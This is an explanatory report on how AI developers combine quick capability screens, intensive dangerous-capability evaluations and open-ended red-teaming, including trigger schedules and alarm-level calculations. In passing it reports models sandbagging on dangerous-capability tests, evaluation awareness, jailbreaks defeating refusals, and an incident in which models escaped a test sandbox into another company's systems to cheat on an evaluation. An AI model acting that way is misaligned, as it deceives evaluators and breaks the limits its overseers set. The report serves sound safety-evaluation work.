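# Combining capability screens, open-ended red-teaming and intensive dangerous-capability evaluations in AI risk assessment

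## Three kinds of test and the question each answers

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Developers who run these tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that act with little human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review with contributions from over 100 experts, companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether to release a model.

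How much a chatbot would help someone make a biological weapon depends less on how much biology it knows than on which of the person's missing pieces it can supply. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer by Carter Musheno from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs in place, such as money, training or equipment. The model adds a few more, and the rest stay missing. A state laboratory may lack only one or two rungs. A novice with no laboratory training lacks nearly all of them, and a chatbot can't provide a pathogen or hands-on skill.

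Evaluators therefore begin by writing down a threat model, which describes a route from something the model can do to a specific harm and names the actor and the steps. For the novice, the steps are roughly planning, getting materials, laboratory work and release, and a chatbot may help much more at one step than at another. Musheno reports a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology task as people with only the internet. In a laboratory trial with 153 participants, by contrast, help from mid-2025 models had no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. Researchers call an experiment that compares people with and without the model an uplift trial.

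A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer has said that stronger safeguards are needed. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. According to the *ChatGPT agent* system card (the developer's published report on tests and safeguards), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that this product had reached the threshold but switched on the matching safeguards anyway. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out real help to novices. It is hard to decide what test score would show that a model can "meaningfully" help. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, still treated it as a long-term aim to define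 in advance which results would count as over a threshold. Because measurements also err and models improve after testing, a careful developer keeps a safety margin between the measured result and the threshold.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

A model's first answer to a plain question is a poor guide to its ability. Elicitation means getting the model to show its full ability through better prompts, extra training on similar tasks, more computing time, tools such as web access, and software that lets it work through a problem in many steps. The gains can be large. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), cites CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that Meta ran without any such effort. Google used basic elicitation techniques to raise performance on one class of those tests from 5% to 100%.

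Refusals also hide a model's abilities. A commercial chatbot will normally decline to help with a weapon, which shows that its safety training worked on that request but not whether the model could have helped. Developers therefore test a helpful-only model, a version they have trained not to refuse. An attacker might gain similar access to the model's abilities by finding prompts that defeat the refusals, or by stealing the model and training it not to refuse.

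A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues say that models now recognise tests more often, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. It is technically possible for a model to hold back. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, cites research in which experimenters got language models to do badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their scores on general ones. The review concludes from such difficulties that an evaluation can confirm that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

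### What each kind of test is for

Thorough testing takes specialists weeks, so it is impractical to do all of it on every version of every model. Developers therefore need a screen, a quick and usually automated test that they can run often and across many areas, to find out whether a model could be near a threshold. For the novice with the weapon, a screen might consist of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting, with a second model grading the answers against a rubric that biologists wrote. The developer runs the screen at trigger points, such as a doubling of training compute. It also sets an alarm level in advance, which is the score at which a fuller test must follow.

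The questions in a screen should be easier than the real task, so that a model passes the alarm level before it comes near the threshold. Stein-Perlman argues that an easier test can even be more informative while a model is far from danger, because a weak model scores close to zero on a very hard test even after small gains. A high score is weak evidence of danger, since a model can answer textbook questions correctly and still be useless to a beginner whose experiment has just failed.

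An intensive evaluation is meant to determine whether the model is over the threshold. The developer tries as hard as it can to elicit the dangerous capability, asks experts to judge whether the model's help would work in practice, and may run an uplift trial with novices.

Screens and intensive evaluations both depend on an existing threat model, and even careful testing will not add a route to harm that the threat model omits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of long context, the ability of newer models to take in very long documents. An assessment of biological risk might assume that the danger lies in what a model learned during training. If a user can give the model a pile of technical papers, it can help with knowledge it did not have before that conversation, even though its score on a quiz about what it remembers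 from training would be unchanged.

Open-ended red-teaming is adversarial exploration of a model without a fixed task list, meant to find unexpected capabilities, behaviours or routes to harm. Without it, evaluators are left to discover these by accident. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their isolated test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Evaluators who looked only at the score on the assigned tasks could have mistaken the cheating for skill.

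The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers by effort. It estimates that automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and full expert red-teaming, sometimes with uplift trials, can take several weeks. Open-ended exploration has no comparable schedule because it has no defined endpoint.

| | Screen | Intensive evaluation | Open-ended red-teaming |
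|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could the model be near a threshold? | Is it over the threshold? | What were the other tests not designed to see? |
| Cost | Low per run, once questions and grader exist | High: specialists' time, sometimes human trials | High per hour; the developer chooses how many hours |
| Time | Days, or 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting | 1–2 weeks up to several weeks | No natural end |
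| Breadth | Many areas, shallowly | A few threat models, in depth | Unlimited in principle; in practice, whatever the testers think of trying |
| Repeatability | High | Mixed: automated parts repeat well, expert probing less so | Low: results vary with the team, its instructions and its tools |
| Who does the work | Engineers and automatic graders, using experts' questions | Domain experts, elicitation specialists, trial participants | Red-teamers with varied expertise, inside and outside the company |
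| Typical error | Missed danger after weak elicitation; false alarm from book knowledge | Ability that elicitation failed to bring out; a sound answer about the wrong threat model | A problem missed without anyone knowing; a striking output that leads to no real harm |

A test's detection rate, the probability that it finds a problem that exists, is much easier to estimate for a screen than for open-ended red-teaming. A developer can roughly estimate a screen's rate by running the screen and the intensive evaluation on the same models and comparing the results. Red-teaming can't be checked this way because nobody has a full list of the problems red-teamers could have found.

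### Two confusions about red-teaming

People use "red-teaming" for both capability tests and safeguard tests, which take similar skills but establish different facts. In the novice case, red-teamers testing capability use the helpful-only model, with the filters off, to find out how much it could help the novice. Red-teamers testing safeguards try to get past the protections on the product customers will use. A refusal is a valid result in a safeguard test, but it spoils a capability test because it hides what the model can do. A successful jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals) shows that a safeguard is weak, but someone still has to judge whether the model's answer would help anyone build anything.

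If a developer reports only that red-teamers could not get weapons advice out of the finished product, readers can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or its safeguards worked. This matters if someone steals the model or finds a new jailbreak, because the safeguards may then fail, while a model that lacks the knowledge still won't be able to give the advice. Safeguard tests also need their own margin because, as Stein-Perlman points out, a product's users collectively have far more time than any red team, and they will have later techniques as well.

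The other confusion is about what testers are looking for. A virologist who spends a week checking whether a model can talk a beginner through one step of a known threat model is doing part of an intensive evaluation, however freely the conversation runs. Campos and colleagues call red-teaming open-ended only if it isn't restricted to predefined categories of risk. The AI Security Institute distinguishes scenario-based probing, where experts test whether a model can help with steps they specified beforehand, from goal-based probing, where they give it a broad aim such as "make a lot of money" and see how far it gets. Goal-based probing falls between intensive evaluation and open-ended red-teaming. Testers may well discover a new way to cause a harm already on their list, but they are less likely to discover a harm that nobody listed, because they chose the aim in advance.

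Directed and open-ended red-teaming also inform different decisions. Directed red-teaming changes the developer's estimate of how far a model has progressed along a known route to harm. A serious open-ended finding should change the threat model, and the developer then has to design new evaluations. A company can spend hundreds of expert hours on directed biology testing without doing any open-ended red-teaming.

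### From expert probing to fixed thresholds and back

Early work on biological risk relied on experts probing models. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes how, over six months, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts testing its model. They began by defining threat models, which set out what information is dangerous, how the pieces combine to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers must be to matter. The experts worked through a secure interface without the public service's monitoring and enforcement tools, but they still had to learn to jailbreak the model. It sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though infrequently in most of the areas they studied, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic judged that the model probably gave attackers little help at the time but that this help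 was growing fairly fast, and warned that without safeguards the risk could become real within two to three years. It kept the details secret, so outsiders had to take the finding largely on trust. Although the experts could converse freely with the model, this was directed red-teaming, and Anthropic wanted to turn their knowledge into automated evaluations repeatable at scale.

Fixed thresholds followed within months. The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy dates from 19 September 2023, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own frameworks, and at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 sixteen developers pledged to publish such documents. A threshold is of little use without a test that a company can repeat on the next model, and developers built suites of these tests. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness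 Framework* (2025) explained that the company now improved models more often, sometimes without a major training run, and had built a growing set of automated evaluations to keep pace. Experts still did "deep dives" to check that those evaluations measured the right things.

Open-ended testing returned as a stated requirement in 2025. In February, Campos and colleagues called for extensive open-ended red-teaming by both developers and third parties. In July, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, committed its signatories to open-ended testing aimed at "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Company policies still fell short at the end of the year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies on whether they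 commit to a process for identifying new kinds of risk, and gave each between 0 and 10%. Amazon and G42 mentioned that red-teaming might reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA that it might test for emerging ones, but no company described a process for finding them. The scoring follows the framework of Campos and colleagues, who belong to the same organisation, SaferAI, so SaferAI was grading companies strictly against its own standard. The scores also cover only what companies commit to in their frameworks, and some may do more open-ended testing than that.

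## Deciding when each test is run

A test result describes a model on one day, with the tools it had then. Developers keep training the model for months, connect it to new software and give more people access to it. They must decide which of these changes require a new test and how thorough it should be. Writing the schedule down beforehand makes tests harder to skip when a team is in a hurry to launch.

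### Choosing trigger points

Early schedules based the timing of tests on training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They used a measure called effective compute, which also accounts for better training methods. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), three times the computation combined with methods three times as efficient counts as a nine-fold increase in effective compute.

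Much of a model's ability now comes from post-training, when the developer turns the raw model into an assistant or agent and teaches it to reason at length. A testing schedule tied only to compute can miss these gains. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than the older approach needed. Developers therefore also test after post-training phases.

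Elicitation techniques keep improving, so a model can become more dangerous even if nobody retrains it. OpenAI treats the capabilities found in any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of a model. Reassessing the model on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, helps account for improvements in elicitation that the developer may not have noticed.

Other trigger points are changes to a model's tools or to who has access to it. A web browser or a laboratory ordering system may let a model carry out a step that it could previously only describe. Wider access inside the company adds people who could misuse the model or leak it. Release is the last moment when the developer fully controls who has the model, and a developer that publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can't take them back. OpenAI's framework therefore covers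 changes such as letting customers fine-tune an existing model or publishing its weights, if those changes make earlier reports on the model out of date.

Anyone with the training log can check triggers based on compute totals or dates, but these are only loosely related to danger. Triggers more closely related to danger usually require judgement. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers small updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but it is hard to see how the company would notice such an increase without first testing the update.

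### How OpenAI moves from a screen to a deeper test

OpenAI's framework, whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, has the most explicit path from less intensive tests to more intensive ones. The company first decides whether a planned deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't already address. If so, it screens the model with "scalable evaluations", which are automated tests of skills related to the threshold. Each screen has an alarm level, called an "indicative threshold", which is a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold.

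Staff then send the results in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group has three main options:

1. It can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend the matching safeguards.
2. It can find that the model has not crossed it, if the scores stayed below their alarm levels, and recommend no further action.
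3. It can ask for a "deep dive", which may include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or tests by outside organisations.

OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

Under this procedure, an alarm does not automatically lead to an intensive evaluation, or deep dive. The group can go straight to safeguards, much as OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent, which saves weeks and is the more cautious choice. It can also order a deep dive after a low score if it distrusts the test. But the procedure doesn't require the group to choose the more cautious option, and it sets no deadline for a deep dive. The group has the same discretion near "Critical", OpenAI's highest threshold, where the framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*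 (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the evaluations, so outsiders can't easily judge how good the alarms are.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation, and the new document keeps the same sequence of screens followed by deeper checks.

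The procedure had a serious trial in August 2026, before the release of a model called Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. After further evaluations, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold. The two announcements were 25 days apart, which is a long time if a developer plans to start testing just before a launch.

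OpenAI had expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August it was still working on the new version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The screen and the follow-up ran in the intended order, but the rules for what should happen next weren't ready.

### The EU Code and METR's example schedule

Under Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points during a model's life and a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. Each signatory chooses its own trigger points.

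METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a company might write to comply. METR is a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. In the November 2025 version, an imaginary developer starts assessing risk when the main training run begins. It then runs light, possibly automated tests:

- at each two-fold increase in effective compute
- after each post-training phase
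- before it gives new teams access to the model
- before it gives the model new tools or other abilities
- before it uses the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new capabilities on benchmarks.

The developer runs the full assessment before release and whenever there is a material change, for example in the model's capabilities or tools. It also repeats the assessment at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It can skip this repeat if nothing relevant about the model has changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

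The exception for an unchanged model is the most questionable. A model with the same weights and tools can still become more useful to an attacker as elicitation improves, and the calendar trigger is meant to catch that. The exception for a coming release is easier to defend because the new model must get its own full assessment, though the new model may be late and the old one may stay on the market.

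To decide when to escalate, OpenAI compares a score with a fixed alarm level, while METR's imaginary developer asks whether the model has changed materially since the last full assessment. METR's approach can catch a large jump that ends just below an alarm level. It can miss gradual improvement, because ten small steps may add up to a large one without any of them looking material. The six-monthly assessment limits how long that can go on.

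METR also quotes the Commission's guidelines, which treat later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, whether it happens before or after release. A company therefore can't avoid continuous assessment by calling each fine-tuned version a new model. The numbers in the example, such as doubling, are only illustrative, and METR leaves a blank for the developer to justify its trigger points. METR says that it does not consider the document state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

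### Why fixed intervals lost favour

Anthropic used to have one of the most precise schedules. Its policy required a comprehensive assessment after a four-fold increase in effective compute or three months of post-training improvements. It also included a buffer, so that tests would give warning while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the capability threshold.

The interval between tests has to be smaller than the buffer. Suppose the buffer is six-fold, tests are run after every four-fold growth in effective compute, and a model falls just short of the alarm level in one test. By the next test, it will have at most two thirds of the effective compute at which it would reach the threshold, so the developer still has some room to run an intensive evaluation. If the interval were also six-fold, the model could be at the threshold before anyone tested it again. In either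 case, better post-training or tools would use up the margin faster.

This calculation depends on knowing how large the buffer is. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the six-fold buffer, and that it could not predict such buffers with confidence using its techniques. It had relied on rough predictions instead. The second version of the policy, in October 2024, replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how further progress would affect the results.

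The same version lengthened the calendar interval from three months to six. Anthropic explained that under the shorter interval its teams had tested frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late and said that the delay had improved the elicitation. Some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. These omissions matter more than the three-day delay, because a punctual test with weak elicitation can give false reassurance.

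Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024 aimed to test models at every six-fold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The 2025 revisions dropped these figures. Instead, the company committed to testing its most powerful models regularly and setting alert levels to flag when a model might reach a threshold before the next round of tests. The buffer is still linked to the interval between tests, but outsiders no longer have a figure against which to check that interval.

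Anthropic has since moved further from fixed triggers. Version 3.4 of its policy has been in force since July 2026 and was still listed as current on Anthropic's policy page on 2 December. Under it, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all of its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model that it determines to be significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days if it determines that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed, either from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings or from automating research.

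These deadlines apply to publishing and don't fix when Anthropic must run tests. Both off-cycle triggers depend on Anthropic having "determined" that a model is more capable or more dangerous, which it can hardly do without tests. In practice, it also publishes a system card with each new model, so it still tests models at release. But readers can't tell from the policy how often Anthropic will screen a model during training. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the new reports as a gain in transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. It argued that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow.

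Fixed rules also stop helping to schedule tests when models are so close to a threshold that every new one triggers a deeper assessment. The sensible response is to make that assessment routine, as Anthropic did. In February 2026 it said that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research, and that doing so needed more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already committed to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

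### Counting the tests in one training run

Suppose a developer is training a model that will end with 16 times the effective compute of the last one it fully assessed. The run takes 80 days and adds effective compute at a constant rate. The new model matches the old one's effective compute on day 5, then reaches twice that amount on day 10, four times on day 20, eight times on day 40 and 16 times on day 80.

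Three post-training phases, two expansions of internal access and one new tool would add six more screens, one for each change. Every rule also requires a full assessment before release.

| Compute rule | Compute screens | Days on which they fall | Total with the six other screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every two-fold increase | 4 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 10 |
| Every four-fold increase | 2 | 20, 80 | 8 |
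| Every six-fold increase | 1 | 30 | 7 |

The two-fold rule requires four times as many compute screens as the six-fold rule, but the total number of screens rises only from 7 to 10. For a model that goes through several rounds of post-training, the choice between the two rules matters less than whether the developer tests after those rounds. Some of the other screens may be combined, for example when a post-training phase ends the day before wider access begins.

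Under the six-fold rule, the last 50 days of the run pass without a screen while effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. The next screen would fall at 36 times the old model's effective compute, which this run never reaches. The two-fold rule also leaves 40 days between its last two screens, because each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. A maximum of 30 days between screens would add one between those two, on day 70.

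Early in the run, doublings come quickly. If a screen takes two weeks, the upper end of the AI Security Institute's estimate, the results of the day-10 screen would arrive on day 24, after the next screen had started. Testing at every doubling is useful only if the developer has automated screening well enough to read each result before the next test is due, and if someone has the authority to stop the run when a result is bad.

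### Red-teaming that waits for an alarm

Under pure escalation, developers run expensive tests only after a cheap one finds signs of danger. This makes sense for intensive evaluations, because the screen and the evaluation test for the same danger. A model that can't answer basic questions about growing a virus is unlikely to be much help to someone trying to make one, provided the elicitation was good.

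Open-ended red-teaming is different because it can find dangers the screens don't cover, but may miss them if it is run only after a screen raises an alarm. Suppose the screens cover biology, hacking and AI research, and the model has a dangerous ability in a fourth area that nobody has listed. Red-teamers will examine the model only if it sets off an alarm in one of the three listed areas, and even then the developer will probably ask them to concentrate on that area. If one model in five sets off an alarm, and the unlisted danger is unrelated to the alarms, nobody looks for it in four cases out of five, however skilled the red-teamers are. The real odds may be somewhat better, since more capable models are likely both to set off more alarms and to have more unlisted dangers.

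Fixed tests can miss failures that appear when a model is used. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work for long periods without help, and *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests based on these failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. The case shows that a model can need investigation even when the existing tests give no reason for it. It doesn't prove that red-teamers would have found the failures first, because they appeared during ordinary use. Anthropic had already stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance in October 2024, partly because they "may miss emerging risks".

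As written, OpenAI's framework is close to pure escalation. It treats expert red-teaming as one form of deep dive, meant to check the findings of the automated tests, and the Safety Advisory Group decides whether to request it. The EU Code avoids the problem at one point, before a model's release, because a company must then carry out a full assessment that includes open-ended testing, whatever the screens found.

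Escalation saves time and specialist labour, which is a serious argument for it. If each intensive evaluation took four weeks, running one at all ten trigger points in the example would take 40 weeks of testing for an 80-day training run. Open-ended red-teaming could add any amount of time to that. The people who can do it well are often the specialists who also design screens and improve elicitation, and Anthropic's experience with its three-month interval suggests that overloading them makes the tests worse. Findings from early in training also go out of date quickly, because post-training will change the model's behaviour.

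These are good reasons not to red-team at every trigger point, but they don't justify making all red-teaming depend on an alarm. A developer could set aside a fixed number of hours for it at the few points where a model becomes newly usable or newly powerful. In the example, this might mean three sessions alongside the ten screens: one after the last post-training phase, one when the model gets its new tool, and one before release. Fixing the hours in advance limits the added work, and red-teamers still examine every major model, including those with low scores.

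Intensive evaluations should also sometimes take place without an alarm. If a screen is badly designed or the elicitation is weak, the screen will not raise an alarm as the model improves. If intensive evaluations are run only after an alarm, nobody will then run the fuller test that could expose the mistake. OpenAI's framework mentions "periodic deeper dives" to validate its automated tests but sets no interval for them. The six-monthly full assessment in METR's example would serve this purpose for models on the market, subject to its exceptions.

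### Testing before internal use

Every scheme described here requires some kind of assessment or published analysis at release, but several dangers begin earlier. Before a model is released, someone can steal it, an employee can misuse it, or, if it runs code, it can break out of its test environment, as in the Hugging Face incident. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. It temporarily slowed its own training while it strengthened its safeguards. A company may also use a new model for months to write code and do research before customers see it. A test just before release would then come after the period in which the model had the most access to the company's own systems.

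Companies have not always finished safety testing before deploying a model broadly inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked developers whether external safety tests had taken place before or after this deployment. One company answered that they had finished afterwards. Another said that all external evaluations of situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), scheming and cyber-offence had come before. That answer leaves unclear when outsiders tested for help with biological weapons. Both answers are self-reported, and practice may have changed since.

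The written rules cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to AI agents that only its staff use if they represent a substantial increase in capability. For other models still in development, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to test if its forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. A developer that underestimates how fast a model is improving could therefore fail to schedule the test that would correct the forecast. The narrower Frontier Governance Framework covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from models circumventing oversight. The 30 days in Anthropic's rule start once the company has determined that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, so staff may already be using the model by then. The rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, perhaps because Anthropic expects few of its own staff to seek them,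 although someone could steal the model before release.

METR's example is stricter on this point, since its hypothetical developer runs the light tests before it gives new teams access and before it uses the model for significant internal operations. These tests take much less work than a full assessment, and the developer can still hold the model back at that stage without disappointing customers. A model that will do a lot of autonomous work inside the company should get more than a light test, because it may have as much access as any customer's agent.

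Tests that give a capable model tools carry some risk themselves, so the developer has to secure the test environment first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, says that the company contains models in isolated environments during research, then tests their alignment and monitors them closely when staff begin to use them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation even earlier, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI described its guidelines as early and said it was still working on a framework to codify them.

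## Building a cheap screen and setting its alarm level

When a screen raises no alarm, the developer skips the intensive evaluation, at least for now. To justify this, it needs a reason to believe that a model over the capability threshold would have scored higher on the screen. The reason can come from the screen's tasks, from past models' results on both tests, or from a comparison with a model the developer has already judged safe.

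### An easier version of the same test

The simplest screen to justify is a strictly easier version of the intensive evaluation, with the same tasks but added hints or more attempts. Any model that can pass the intensive evaluation can also pass the screen, so the screen will raise the alarm first.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, gives an example of such a pair in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In one hacking exercise, a model has to break into a practice server and find a hidden string of text. The hard version of the instructions gives it only a file and the server's address. The easy version adds that the server accepts only whitelisted inputs and that the model should find a way to exploit the whitelist. A model too weak to work this out alone may still succeed with the hint.

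Stein-Perlman argues that a screen of this kind adds no risk, but this holds only if the developer elicits the model's capabilities equally well in the screen and the full test. A model that has web access only in the full test could fail the screen's easier tasks and still pass the harder ones. Dividing a long task into fixed steps can also cause the screen to miss a capability, because a model may fail one step yet complete the whole task by another route.

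Some intensive evaluations take a lot of time and resources even when the task is made easier. A laboratory uplift trial, for example, needs novices, lab space and several weeks even if the experiment is simple.

### A separate test that tracks the capability

The developer can instead use a different test whose scores tend to rise with the dangerous capability, such as a set of virology questions. A model over the threshold might still do poorly on this screen, so Stein-Perlman proposes setting the alarm level lower when the relation between the two is less predictable. Evaluators may eventually be able to say that a model below a certain score on the screen will almost certainly stay below a certain score on the full evaluation.

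Suppose three past models turned out to be over the threshold, and had scored 70, 78 and 85 on the screen. An alarm set at their average, just under 78, would have missed the model that scored 70. An alarm at 70 would have caught all three, but could still miss the next model over the threshold. If that model is similar in kind to the other three, it has a one in four chance of scoring lowest of all. To bring that chance down to 5%, the developer would need 19 past models that were over the threshold, far more than it is likely to have. It therefore has to set the alarm below the lowest score among those it has, and use judgement to decide how far below.

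The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes its members' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The report lists some tests that developers use as screens. For biology, these include LAB-Bench, a set of practical research tasks, and the WMDP benchmark, which tests knowledge that might interest an attacker. Developers can also measure how well a model predicts the next word in scientific texts. This gives a rather vague warning, but an early one, because it works during training, before the model can follow instructions well enough to take an ordinary test.

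Tests of this kind work best when abilities improve together. The Forum accepts that abilities sometimes improve unevenly, so two models can do equally well on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for a weapon. Domain experts then have to identify the areas that the general tests would miss.

### Comparison with an earlier model

A developer that has already judged a similar model safe can compare the new model with it instead of estimating where the threshold falls on the screen's scale. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. If the new model is less capable across the board than one that was safe without special safeguards, it should be safe without them too. If it is about as capable as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can release it with the same ones. This method suits the smaller, cheaper models that companies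 release alongside their best ones.

The Forum also considers the case where a model is somewhat better than the earlier one. If the model is far from a threshold, a modest gain may not call for deeper testing, because even a large measurement error would leave it well short. The same gain could be real progress towards danger if the model is already close. Many developers therefore decide in advance how much scores must rise, or how much time must pass, before they run a fuller assessment, however distant the threshold seems.

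A comparison of scores can miss a new kind of ability. The Forum suggests that a model could need a thorough assessment if a new type of input would let it help with laboratory work, even when its general scores are below those of the leading models.

The EU Code has formal conditions for this shortcut. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which is the full text of its safety chapter, a developer can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if:

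- it foresees no materially different route to harm
- the model scores no higher on any of the relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk
- it knows of no other difference between the models, for example in architecture or tools, that would materially raise the risk.

A model that qualifies needs no independent external evaluation for that risk, so the choice of reference model matters. Normally the reference must have been through a full risk assessment. But a model on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also serve if the developer knows enough about it and has no other grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore base a comparison on a model that nobody assessed to the Code's standard. This loophole should matter less each year, since few new models from leading developers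 will score as low as those of mid-2025. If a reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped, which is a long time for a model already in use.

It is also hard to show that one model scores no higher than another. With 400 questions and scores near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 points for each model's score and about 3.5 points for the difference between two scores, so a real gain of five points could be mistaken for noise. The developer can reduce the error in the difference by giving both models the same questions and comparing their results on each one.

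Small gains can add up here, as under METR's example schedule. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that slight increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even when each release looks acceptable. Developers can prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had an intensive evaluation, rather than the last one that passed a comparison.

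They should also keep the raw scores. Shanghai AI Laboratory ranks models on a combined scale that, for each benchmark, gives the weakest model in the group 0 and the strongest 1. When a stronger model joins the group, the others' rescaled scores fall even though their answers haven't changed. The scale is fine for ranking, but a fixed alarm level on it would mean something different each time the group changed.

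### Calculating the alarm level

For the easier version and the separate test, the developer needs a number. A simple way to get one is to start from the threshold and subtract everything that could make a dangerous model look safe:

alarm level = threshold on the screen's scale − largest growth expected before the next test − elicitation gap − allowance for measurement error

The figures in this example are invented.

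| Term | Points | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the screen's scale | 70 | The lowest score to expect from a model over the threshold, based on past models that took both tests |
| Growth before the next test | 10 | The largest rise between two screens so far, or more if training is speeding up |
| Elicitation gap | 8 | The difference between quick and full elicitation, from running the screen both ways on one model |
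| Measurement error | 4.9 | 1.96 standard errors, for a screen of 400 questions |

The alarm level is 70 − 10 − 8 − 4.9, or about 47. A model that scores just under this might have a true score of 52 if it had bad luck with the questions. Full elicitation would bring it to 60, and by the next screen it could reach 70. An alarm level of 55 would let this model through, even though 55 is 15 points below the threshold of 70.

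The terms also show which changes would raise the alarm level most. A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms for the same protection. Using four times as many questions would halve the measurement error but raise the alarm level by only about 2.5 points. Testing twice as often would raise it by about five points if scores grow steadily. Full elicitation in every screen would raise it by eight points, but each screen would take much more work.

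If training continues during an intensive evaluation, the growth term has to cover the length of the evaluation as well as the time to the next screen. In the example, a model that scores just below the alarm level could be at the threshold by the time the next screen flags it. If the intensive evaluation then takes four weeks, the model may be over the threshold throughout. The developer can either subtract four more weeks of growth when setting the alarm level or stop training until it has the result. Stein-Perlman similarly says that a developer using easier tests near a danger threshold should have the full ones ready to run or be prepared to pause.

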